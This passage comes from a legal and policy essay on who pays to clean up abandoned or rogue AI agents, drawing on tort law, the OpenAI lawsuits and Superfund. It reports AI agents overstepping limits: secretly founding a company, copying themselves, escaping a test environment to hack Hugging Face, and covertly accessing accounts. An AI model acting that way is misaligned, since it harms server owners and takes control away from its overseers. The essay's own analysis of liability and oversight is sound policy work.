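A rich launcher can become judgment-proof on purpose, for example by setting up a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank to launch the agent. Courts can sometimes hold the parent company responsible, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but the victim has to find the parent and persuade the court to do so. Fagan describes a version without a subsidiary, in which the owner secretly takes the agent's profits but makes the agent look like an independent contractor, so that someone else seems responsible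 for its accidents.

### Strict liability and Orphan AI

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the launcher was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, which is useful when the evidence is in the launcher's records or has disappeared.

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, to look for gaps between existing patents, and gives it a general instruction to make a profit. Without telling anyone, Orphan AI sets up a separate company, Orphan, Inc., which uses some of its discoveries to sell medical software. Parent did not order this and may not have been able to foresee it.

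Fagan argues that Parent should own Orphan, Inc. under the principle of accession, by which the owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected with it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Courts could also make Parent strictly liable for harm Orphan AI causes, even harm that careful programming would not have prevented, since it would be odd for Parent to own the profits without being responsible for the damage.

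The example is deliberately far-fetched. US law does not generally let software run a company with no people behind it, and under the uniform rules for limited liability companies, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members. But the answer also applies to simpler cases, such as an agent that starts 40 copies of itself that its launcher never asked for. The launcher would be liable for the original and all 40 copies.

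Strict liability does not help when a launcher has no money, and may make things slightly worse. Under negligence, a launcher who buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the agent is abandoned anyway. Buying it removes an expected loss of 10% of the launcher's assets, so it is worthwhile for anyone with more than $100,000. Under strict liability, the careful launcher still faces the remaining 1% risk, so the threshold rises to $111,000. Shavell found the same pattern in 1986. However, strict liability makes careful launchers pay for the cleanups that still happen, while under negligence the hosts pay for them.

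If nobody can trace the launcher, Fagan would assign the agent a new owner. An agent on a company's private servers would belong to that company, while an agent in the cloud would belong to whoever first gained control of it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal after catching it. Making the company the owner seems fair when a former employee left the agent running, because the company had the best chance to notice it. But if the agent broke in from outside, the same rule would make the host pay for the cleanup, as happened with Conficker.

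Giving ownership to the finder works only if the agent is worth owning. Spore.fun's original agent had about $114,000 in its wallet and would have attracted many hunters, but nobody would want to claim an agent that came with a $570,000 cleanup bill. Fagan recognizes this and suggests that governments or charities pay bounties for capturing harmful agents. That could speed up the search, but somebody still has to fund the bounty, and hunters would need an exemption from anti-hacking laws. A bounty for only the first capture would also leave the other 39 copies running.

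### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Some disasters would be so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies little reason to prevent them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge for such risks earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that its maker can pay for. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

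Suppose each launch of a self-copying agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The disaster adds $1 million to the expected cost of each launch, but the launcher could never pay $10 billion. A court would have to add $100 million to each award for the smaller incidents to collect that $1 million per launch, because those incidents happen only once in a hundred launches.

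The sum is only as accurate as the estimate of the disaster's probability. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the right addition is $10 million, and nobody has records of past disasters that would show which estimate is correct. US courts might not allow either amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and these would be 10 or 100 times those damages.

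Weil's proposal could still give a company such as OpenAI, which could pay a large award, good reason to prevent the first small accident. It would make no difference to a launcher with $50,000, who already can't pay the ordinary damages. It also requires a victim with an actual loss to bring the first case, so it would not fund the removal of an agent that had not yet caused harm.

### Developers and insurers

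Another option when launchers cannot pay is to hold someone with more money liable. If courts made developers liable for the $570,000 cleanup, a $10,000 safeguard would reduce a developer's expected liability by $51,300, so the developer would probably make it a condition of using the model. The developer could cover the safeguard and the remaining risk by charging about $15,700 per launch, and the agent that earns $20,000 would still be worth launching.

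A developer can also build an end date into its agent software for all its customers at once, but it can't control whether a customer remembers to shut an agent down. If the developer always pays, customers have even less reason to do so, so the developer would need a right to recover the money from careless customers or to refuse to serve them. One expert cited in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then suing the manufacturer.

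Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. An insurer that can check for the safeguard would charge at least $5,700 with it and $57,000 without it, so the launcher would save far more on the premium than the safeguard costs. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge everyone the same, and nobody gains by buying the safeguard. Shavell warned in 1986 that insurance can make people less careful when insurers cannot observe what they do. Even then, compulsory insurance would pay for the cleanup, as long as hosts refused to run uninsured agents.

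### Innovation, open models and unforeseeable conduct

Critics object that heavy liability would stop people from launching useful agents. A launcher who gives a tool away might create $100,000 of value for its users and earn nothing, so even a $15,700 charge could end the project. This is a good objection for research and free software. But sparing every launcher the cost of cleanup is a poor way to support them, because it helps careless launchers most and makes hosts pay. A public grant for useful agents would support innovation without encouraging launchers to abandon their agents.

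Open models are a harder problem. A developer that publishes its model's weights earns nothing from each download and cannot control who runs the model or for how long. If it had to pay for every abandoned agent built on the model, it might stop publishing, and people would lose tools such as the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate its own breach. Courts in one country would also struggle to collect from a developer in another. These are good reasons to limit developers' liability to models they run for customers, but then nobody else is left to pay when a launcher using an open model cannot.

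Some critics argue that it is unfair, or at least useless, to make a company pay for conduct it could not have foreseen. Companies sued for negligence can already raise that defence, but it gets weaker with each incident. The Independent Tribune points out that frequent hacking by agents would make the next case easier to foresee. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an executive at the security firm KnowBe4 argues that courts will focus on whether the organization could reasonably have prevented the harm, and that a "misconfiguration" may be evidence of negligence rather than an excuse.

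Liability will not make a launcher more careful about harm the launcher could not have prevented. It can still affect whether the agent is worth launching, and it decides whether the launcher or a stranger bears the loss. Abandonment is also easy to foresee, even though nobody can predict everything an agent will do, because some owners will die, go bankrupt or lose interest.

### American law

California's law AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), these defendants cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame.

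AB 316 sets a rule before harm occurs, but it doesn't create a new right to payment. It makes existing claims harder to resist, and it covers only harm to the person who sues. A city that removed a harmless-looking agent from its servers before it caused harm would need another legal basis for billing the launcher.

American hacking laws are useful here because they treat some cleanup work as a loss in itself. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in in its definition of loss, though a private claim based on such costs generally requires at least $5,000 of them within a year. California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, even if nothing was altered.

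This would still leave most of the bill for the hypothetical cleanup unpaid. Only 40 of the 100,000 servers contain a copy. If their owners each recovered $5 for inspection and $500 for removal, they would recover $20,200 in total, less than 4% of the bill. The owners of the other 99,960 servers also paid for inspections, but they would have no claim under either law because no agent had entered their machines. There might be no claim at all over a forgotten agent, because its launcher had permission to use the server.

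Intent is another obstacle. The federal law requires an intentional intrusion, and law firms cited in the Independent Tribune note that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in. The closest ruling came on 5 August 2026, when a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose agents had covertly accessed customers' private Amazon accounts. But those agents were acting for the customers, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that act for nobody.

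### The lawsuits against OpenAI

*LASST v. OpenAI* may be the first test of AB 316 against a developer of rogue agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the case in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law and relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. The hacking law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, so LASST must also address intent. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of knowing about the access or being wilfully blind to it.

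LASST was not hacked itself, but it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Its claimed loss is the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*. This claim has precedent in a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and the insurer Aetna, in which the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can lose money in this way when it responds to a threat to its existing mission.

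If LASST wins, the court will therefore have treated the cost of responding to somebody else's agents as a real loss. But the Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, and LASST has not asked for any. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without permission, including through its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes such an order would lead the industry to change how it develops AI. An order could prevent future cleanups if the company obeys it, but it is useless against an agent with no owner. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

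California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second case on 16 November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects a whole community. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state also wants civil penalties, according to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

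OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had found (Farrell 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). His complaint about whom the state sued may be fair, but it also makes it harder for any lab to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

The state's case comes closest to covering cleanup before anyone has suffered a loss, because a court can order whoever created a public nuisance to abate it, meaning to remove the danger. California has used this power on a large scale. In a case about lead paint, courts ordered three companies to pay into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the paint, without waiting for a child in each home to be poisoned. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

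A similar fund could pay for searching servers that might contain an agent, including the 99,960 that turn out to be clean. Bonta applies the same principle in the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It is far from certain that a court would extend that principle to software, and the reported demands focus on OpenAI's future conduct and profits rather than a cleanup fund. By early December, no ruling on OpenAI's liability had been reported in either case. Abatement also requires a defendant who can pay.

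### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for damage that a defect causes. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative instead, and so is more likely to find a liable party that a European court can reach. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either too difficult to prove.

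However, the directive is poorly suited to cleanup. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent destroyed someone's family photos, that person might have a claim, but a cloud company that spent $500,000 searching its servers would not. Nobody would have a claim over an idle agent that had damaged nothing.

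It also focuses on manufacturers, so it usually does not cover a launcher who merely uses an agent, unless that person substantially modifies the product. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Most claims expire ten years after the product enters the market, and a persistent agent could run longer than that.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue developers and users of AI for carelessness. Courts could have ordered them to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that carelessness caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did, so claims for carelessness still depend on each country's own law. Even if adopted, the directive would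 not have paid for cleanup before anyone suffered a loss.

If the responsible company is insolvent or no longer exists, the Product Liability Directive allows but does not require EU countries to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money. These schemes are for people who have already suffered damage.

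## Superfund: charging everyone involved, and a fund for the rest

The American and European rules on AI mostly leave out the cost of dealing with a danger before it hurts anyone, and bills that nobody responsible can afford. In the United States, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), better known as Superfund, has covered both for hazardous waste since 1980. It charges nearly everyone connected with a polluted site and keeps a fund for the remaining costs. It does not apply to software, so Congress would have to pass a new law to treat ownerless agents the same way.

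Congress could have paid for the cleanups out of taxes alone. It chose liability in order to make polluters pay and shift the burden to the private sector, according to RAND's *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability*.

### Who pays, and for what

Section 107 of the act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes four classes of people and companies liable:

1. The current owner or operator of the site.
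2. Anyone who owned or operated the site at the time of the dumping.
3. Arrangers, such as a factory that paid a contractor to get rid of its waste.
4. Transporters who chose the site where they took the waste.

Liability is strict, so a careful company pays too. It is retroactive, so a company pays for waste it dumped legally in 1965. If nobody can show a reasonable way to divide the harm, liability is also joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from any one party.

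Superfund covers a "threatened release" as well as an actual one, and private parties can recover their "necessary costs of response" if their work follows a national plan. A similar law for agents would fill the largest gap in the hacking laws. In the hypothetical cleanup, the owners of the 99,960 clean servers could recover what they spent on inspections if an official plan called for them. A cloud company also could not use its terms of service to escape liability to the government. Under Superfund, a contract can require someone else to reimburse a liable company, but the company remains liable.

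In a typical case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first assesses a site and, if it is among the worst, adds it to the National Priorities List. EPA then looks for responsible parties and tries to get them to clean it up, by agreement or by order. A party that ignores an order without good reason may owe the resulting cost plus up to three times that amount in punitive damages. If nobody does the work, EPA does it with money from the fund and sues to recover what it spent. Anyone who has paid too much can then sue the other parties for contribution, and the court divides the cost as it thinks fair.

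Suppose the government spends $570,000 on the invented cleanup, and a court considers the launcher 70% responsible and a cloud host 30%. The launcher has only $50,000.

| Rule | Launcher pays | Host pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $50,000 | $520,000 | $0 |
| Each party pays its own share | $50,000 | $171,000 | $349,000 |

The $349,000 that the launcher owes and cannot pay is the orphan share. Joint and several liability makes the host pay it instead of the public. This is hard on a host that was 30% to blame, but the host, unlike taxpayers, chose its customer and could have insisted on an end date or a deposit.

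### The limits in Bestfoods and Burlington Northern

A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, left behind thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste, and EPA expected the cleanup to cost tens of millions of dollars. The company that ran the plant from 1965 to 1972 no longer existed, so the government sued its former parent, CPC International, among others. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable for the subsidiary's pollution. The parent pays only if a court can pierce the corporate veil, meaning disregard the legal separation between the two companies, or if the parent itself operated the plant. To count as an operator, it must have managed or carried out work related to the pollution, or made decisions about following environmental rules. Someone who worked only for CPC had dealt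 with the plant's toxic risks, so the Court sent the case back for further review of that person's role.

By the same test, a parent company that only owns shares in the firm that launched an agent would not have to pay. But if the parent's engineers held the agent's keys or decided whether it had an end date, the parent would be liable as an operator, even if its subsidiary had only $1,000 in the bank.

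The second limit concerns the division of the bill. Brown & Bryant, a farm-chemical distributor in Arvin, California, spilled pesticides for 28 years and was insolvent by 1989. By 1998, state and federal agencies had spent more than $8 million on the site. Two railroads had leased the company a small part of the land, and the trial judge worked out their share from the land's area, the length of the lease and the chemicals that had spilled there:

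$$0.19 \times 0.45 \times 0.66 \approx 0.06$$

The judge then raised the share by half as a margin for error, which brought it to 9%. In *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices accepted this rough calculation. They also cleared Shell, which had supplied two of the pesticides and whose share the judge had set at 6%. That left the public with 91% of the bill, or about $7.3 million of the first $8 million. An alert from the law firm Goodwin, *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), called the ruling a "stark shift" away from joint and several liability. Some later courts have resisted the shift. In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II* (2013), for example, a federal appeals court refused to divide the harm.

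Rough division would work badly for agents because the search and the recheck cost $550,000 however many copies there are. Only the cost of removals, at $500 each, depends on the number of copies. A host that ran 4 of the 40 copies could offer to pay 10% of the bill, or $57,000, but cleaning up those four alone would have cost $552,000.

Small shares also give hosts less reason to be careful. The $10,000 expiry safeguard cuts the expected cost of cleanup by $51,300, but a host that expects to pay 9% of any bill would save only about $4,600 by requiring its customers to use it. The host would have to expect to pay about 20% of the bill for the safeguard to be worth its price.

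### What Superfund has achieved

Superfund has moved a great deal of cost onto private companies, but slowly and with a lot of legal work. At the end of September 2025, the list had 1,343 final sites, and EPA had deleted another 459 after successful cleanups (EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*). After 45 years, about a quarter of the sites were finished. EPA deleted only one whole site that fiscal year, though it deleted six more on 20 August 2026 (NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026)).

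Deletion is a demanding measure because a treatment system may have to run for years after construction ends. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that by 2007 construction was complete at about 70% of the sites the federal government did not own. EPA officials told GAO in 2025 that deletions had slowed because budgets had fallen and the remaining sites were harder to clean up. They had earlier listed a lack of responsible parties among the causes of delay.

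Responsible parties were carrying out 70% of long-term cleanups by 1999, according to GAO's *Superfund Program Management Issues*, though EPA had lost the chance to recover almost $2 billion of its own costs. Probst (2018) told Congress that the share of new cleanup projects led by responsible parties had ranged from 32% to 77% a year since 2000. EPA puts private commitments since 1980 at $52.5 billion, including $983 million in fiscal year 2025.

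Much of the early money went to lawyers and consultants. RAND's *Fixing Superfund* estimated that private companies spent $11.3 billion on listed sites through 1991, of which about $4 billion (36%) went on transaction costs such as disputes over who should pay. For insurers, the share was 88% between 1986 and 1989. If transaction costs were 36% of total spending, a $570,000 cleanup would add about $320,000 in transaction costs.

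RAND expected the private share to fall to between 23% and 31% once the cleanups were complete. GAO found that litigation declined as EPA settled more cases, courts resolved legal uncertainties and fewer sites joined the list. A new law for agents would start without settled case law, so its first years would probably be its most expensive. Setting each party's share in the statute could avoid some of that expense.

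The evidence on what the cleanups achieved is mixed. In *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (2008), Greenstone and Gallagher compared housing near the first 400 sites chosen for cleanup with housing near 290 sites that had narrowly missed the list. They found almost no difference in prices or rents, although the average cleanup cost $43 million. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013) used data for smaller areas and found gains, mostly close to the sites. Averages over a whole district may have hidden these gains.

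House prices also leave out dangers that buyers don't know about. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) studied births in five states before and after cleanups, comparing mothers who lived within two kilometres of a site with those who lived two to five kilometres away. Before cleanup, living near a site was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects.

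Cleanup brings land back into use, but liability can keep it empty, because whoever buys a polluted site can become liable as its current owner. Sigman (2010), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, found that state laws with joint and several liability lowered industrial land prices and raised vacancy rates in central cities. Congress had already responded to this problem in 2002 by protecting buyers from liability if they investigate a site before buying it and cooperate with its cleanup. EPA counts more than 10,810 businesses on 739 current or former Superfund sites, with $69 billion in sales in 2025. Those sales don't measure the benefit of cleanup, since many of the businesses would have operated somewhere else.

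The same difficulty could arise with agents. A company that buys a bankrupt host's servers might inherit liability for every agent on them, and so might leave the servers running in a warehouse rather than search them. The law would need to protect buyers who promptly search the servers and report what they find.

### Who fills each role when the waste is an agent

If the host's computer takes the place of the polluted land, most of the Superfund classes have an equivalent.

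| Superfund class | Closest equivalent | Would it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Current owner or operator | The host, and anyone who controls the agent now | Yes, unless a defence applies |
| Owner or operator at the time of the dumping | The launcher, and earlier hosts | Yes |
| Arranger | A launcher or developer who arranges for an agent to run with nobody in charge | Only if that was the intention |
| Transporter | A payment or tool provider that helps the agent move to a new host | Only if it chose the host |

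The condition on transporters would protect most payment companies, because the agent, not the company, chooses which host receives the money. But a deployment service that itself chooses which data centre will run the agent might have to pay.

A law for agents would also have to define when an agent becomes the equivalent of waste. An ownerless agent may look exactly like one that somebody relies on, whereas a leaking drum is clearly waste. Superfund excludes the cost of cleaning up after the normal use of registered pesticides, and it leaves to other laws any pollution that a federal permit allows. An agent with current permission to run could have similar protection until that permission lapsed.

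#### A developer of open models

Shell's part in *Burlington Northern* is the closest precedent for developers. Shell knew that one of its pesticides often spilled during deliveries to Brown & Bryant, and the government argued that it had therefore arranged for the disposal of what spilled. The Supreme Court held that selling a new and useful product does not count as arranging for its disposal, even if the seller knows that some of it will spill. Shell would have been liable only if it had intended the spills, and its safety manuals and discounts for careful distributors suggested that it wanted to prevent them.

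A developer that publishes its model's weights would escape liability even more easily. It may know that some users will abandon their agents, but it doesn't intend them to and has no part in what they do. This protects open models, but it also exempts a company that may be the only one with money, leaving the public to pay its share, as it did with Shell's 6%.

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought that Shell had done more than sell a product. It had made its distributors switch from sealed drums to bulk tanks because that was cheaper, and it had specified the transfer equipment. There were spills at every delivery. A developer that runs the model itself and sells agents that renew their own hosting by default resembles Shell as Ginsburg saw it. The majority's rule would probably clear that developer too, as long as it didn't want anyone to abandon an agent.

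Intent is a poor test of whether developers should pay, because a developer may be able to pass it by publishing a safety manual, even if nobody reads it. A new law could instead charge developers that supply agents without a default end date. Even the developer of an open model could set one at release, though users could remove it later.

#### A cloud host that ignored warnings

The cloud host owns the computers, so it is liable by default. To use the third-party defence, it must show that someone else was solely to blame, that it took due care, and that it guarded against what others might foreseeably do. The defence generally does not cover harm arising from a contract with the defendant, and the launcher was the host's customer. Ignoring warnings would be strong evidence that the host did not take due care.

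If the host had also ignored an official order, it could owe up to $1.71 million in punitive damages on top of the $570,000. That risk would encourage hosts to act on warnings, but also to delete anything suspicious, because a host that wrongly removes a customer's agent might lose a monthly fee, while one that keeps an ownerless agent risks $2.28 million. Customers would need a quick way to appeal removals, and compensation for wrongful ones.

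#### The owner of a hijacked computer

The four classes can be harsh, because the owner of a hijacked computer counts as a current owner. The person who planted the agent is also liable, since the Court said in *Bestfoods* that even a saboteur who sneaks into a plant at night to release its poisons is an operator. But that person may be impossible to find, while the computer's owner has a known address.

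This owner has a better defence than the cloud host because the owner has no contract with the intruder. But the owner has to prove the defence, which includes showing due care. Many people were slow to install the patch against Conficker, and a court might decide that such owners had failed to guard against a foreseeable attack. A lawyer could also easily cost more than the computer.

A law for agents should exempt households and very small businesses that cooperate once somebody notifies them. But a hospital or bank that leaves a known weakness open for two years has staff whose job is to fix such problems, and charging it part of the cleanup bill would encourage it to pay for that work.

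### Charging people for the past

Most Superfund liability comes from old conduct. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in the 1990s that 70% of it could stem from activities before 1981 and 95% from those before 1987. Charging companies for waste from 1965 cannot have made them more careful in 1965, because none could have expected the bill. The billions Superfund has collected are therefore weak evidence that liability prevents pollution.

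Retroactive liability raises money from companies that saved by dumping cheaply. CBO estimated that ending liability for conduct before 1987 could save private companies $2.4 billion a year and raise federal costs by $1.6 billion. The $800 million difference is probably mostly legal and other transaction costs that would have disappeared. Retroactivity can also make people more careful if they expect Congress to use it again, but few people who launch agents are likely to plan for a law that hasn't been written.

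The case for retroactive liability is weaker for agents, since there are few old ones to clean up. A new law could give launchers six months to register or stop any agent already running, and charge them only if they did neither. They would then be paying for a choice they made after the law took effect. This would not help with launchers who had died or lost their keys, or with models that developers had already published and could not recall. Those costs would be added to the orphan share.

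### Paying the orphan share

Somebody has to pay when every responsible party is missing, exempt or broke.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The public | Nothing in particular, though launchers and hosts lose a reason to be careful |
| Levy on computing or model sales | AI companies and their customers | Slightly less use of AI, and care only if careful companies pay less |
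| The agent's own funds | The agent, and anyone who expected its profits | Moving the money out before anyone can seize it |
| Bounties | Whoever funds them | Searching, but also launching agents in order to catch them |

#### Industry taxes and general taxation

Superfund has used the first two sources in turn. Until the end of 1995, most of its money came from three taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Oil companies paid 9.7 cents a barrel, chemical companies paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, and large companies of every kind paid 0.12% of their income above $2 million. Congress chose the 42 chemicals because manufacturers make many others from them, so the government could collect the tax from a limited number of producers.

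The taxes then lapsed, and by the end of fiscal year 2003 the programme had spent all the money they had raised. General taxpayers provided most of its funding for the next two decades. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates and will run until the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in January 2023, is 18 cents a barrel in 2026, and has no end date (KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026)).

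The two taxes provided $1.46 billion for fiscal year 2025 and about $1.61 billion for 2026, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). EPA has no settlement money available for more than half of the sites on the list. Companies do the work themselves at some of those sites, so not all of them are orphan sites, but many depend on the taxes.

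This income has been hard to predict. The government expected almost $1.7 billion from the chemical tax in fiscal year 2024 but received $472.8 million, or 28% of the forecast, according to E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*. The taxes also face political opposition. In February 2026, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey introduced a bill to end the oil tax. Carey says the repeal would make energy cheaper, according to E&E News' *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*. BillTrack50's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* lists the bill as in committee.

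According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters consider the taxes fair because they collect money from companies that may one day be liable, while those companies can still pay. Critics reply that a company pays whether or not it has polluted anything, and that a liable company can pay twice. Both are right. The critics' first point also explains why the taxes do little to prevent pollution, since a careful refinery pays the same 18 cents a barrel as a careless one.

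General taxation has the same weakness and another. Its supporters can fairly say that everybody benefits from clean networks, and it needs no new tax collectors. But the money depends on Congress each year, and it gives the AI industry reason to expect that the public will pay for whatever it leaves behind.

#### A levy on computing or model sales

What the government taxes matters more than the rate of the levy, which could be very small. At 0.1%, every $10 billion of sales would raise $10 million, enough for 17 cleanups like the invented one.

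A levy on sales of access to models would miss open models that people run themselves, so it would push customers slightly towards the agents for which it is hardest to find anyone to charge. A levy on AI chips or rented computing would cover both kinds of model. Like the tax on 42 basic chemicals, it would be easy to collect, because chips and computing have relatively few large sellers. But it would also charge film studios and weather forecasters that use the same chips and have never launched an agent.

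A flat levy would repeat the oil tax's mistake of charging careful and careless companies alike. Hosts that enforce end dates could pay a lower rate, as safe drivers do for insurance, though officials would have to check that the dates were enforced. Early forecasts of the levy's income would probably be inaccurate, so the fund might need to borrow. Congress allowed Superfund to borrow from the Treasury and repay the money by the end of 2032, and a fund for agents could have a similar arrangement.

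#### Taking the agent's money

An agent that earns money may be able to pay for some of its own cleanup, but a forgotten inbox assistant has no money to collect. The $114,000 in the wallet of Spore.fun's original agent would have covered a fifth of the $570,000 bill.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, like that of a company. Victims could sue the agent, courts could fine it or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance. This is meant to give courts a party they can give orders to and assets they can collect. The danger is that people would blame the agent for harm while keeping the profits themselves. Qu and colleagues would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds but still hold liable anyone who materially enabled or profited from it.

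An agent may not need legal personality. American courts can already hear cases against a ship or a sum of money without treating either as a person, and a similar case against an agent's wallet would not shield anyone from liability.

Collecting the money is harder than winning the case. No court can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain, and if the keys are inside a sealed chip, nobody can hand them over. An exchange or stablecoin issuer can help only if it handles the funds. Launchers could also empty the wallet in advance. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that regularly sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. Such an agent would have little left to seize, but investigators might be able to trace the payments to someone who profited from it.

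Whoever seizes an agent's money should not keep it. A police force that kept it would have an incentive to pursue rich, harmless agents and ignore poor, dangerous ones. Sending the proceeds to a common cleanup fund would remove that incentive.

#### Bounties and the right of capture

Hu and Fangting, like Fagan, apply wildlife law's capture rule, under which whoever catches an animal owns it, to ownerless agents. They predict that the rule would create bounty markets and that some agents would attract defenders. Americans protect wild mustangs as heritage but exterminate feral pigs as pests, although both descend from domestic animals. An agent with a large following might be protected as mustangs are.

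The capture rule conflicts with Superfund's first class of liable parties, current owners. A hunter who captures one copy and becomes its owner might have to pay to clean up the other 39. Superfund partly addresses this problem, since people who help with a cleanup under the national plan are not liable for the result unless they are negligent. Hunters working under an official plan for agents could have the same protection.

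Fraud is a more serious problem. In Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid a bounty for each rat's tail. According to the historian Michael Vann, officials began to see live rats without tails, which could go on breeding, and then found people raising rats for the money. Copying an agent is much easier than breeding a rat. At a bounty of $500 a copy, somebody who spent $200 to launch 40 copies could report them all and collect $20,000.

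The expected profit from such a fraud is

$$(1 - p)B - L - pF$$

where p is the chance of getting caught, B is the total bounty, L is the cost of the launch and F is the fine. If officials catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $178,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. A cheat with only $50,000 could not pay that, so officials would have to catch more than 28% of such cheats, or send them to prison.

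The government could pay only for agents that were already running when it announced the bounty. This would rule out new ones if hosts had kept logs showing when each agent started. The government could also pay for evidence that identifies the launcher instead of for captured copies. People who launched agents for the bounty would then have to turn themselves in to collect it, though some might try to frame a stranger.

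If the bounty is paid per copy and the agent can replace lost copies, even an honest hunter has a reason to leave a few alone. A single payment after inspectors confirm that no copies are left would reward finishing the job. But hunters would have to pay for the search in advance, and few could afford to check 100,000 servers.

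## Bonds for oil and gas wells

Oil and gas regulators in the United States collect some of the money for cleanup before drilling starts, whereas under Superfund the government usually looks for it after somebody has polluted a site. Davis, in *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers*, traces the federal bonding requirement to legislation of the 1920s, so there is about a century of experience with making companies secure cleanup costs in advance. Much of that experience is discouraging, but a 2002 reform in Texas had good results.

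### A bill that arrives after the income has stopped

The company that runs a well, known as its operator, generally has to plug it once it no longer produces oil or gas at a profit. According to *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells* (Raimi, Krupnick and colleagues, 2021), a crew checks the steel casing and cement for leaks, cleans out the hole and seals all or part of it with cement. The crew then removes the surface equipment and restores the ground. An unplugged well can contaminate drinking water and give off methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. In Pennsylvania, gas from old wells has collected in basements and blown up houses.

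A well earns nothing by the time it has to be plugged, so the operator has to pay for the plugging from other income. A firm with hundreds of producing wells can do that, but a firm whose last well has run dry probably can't.

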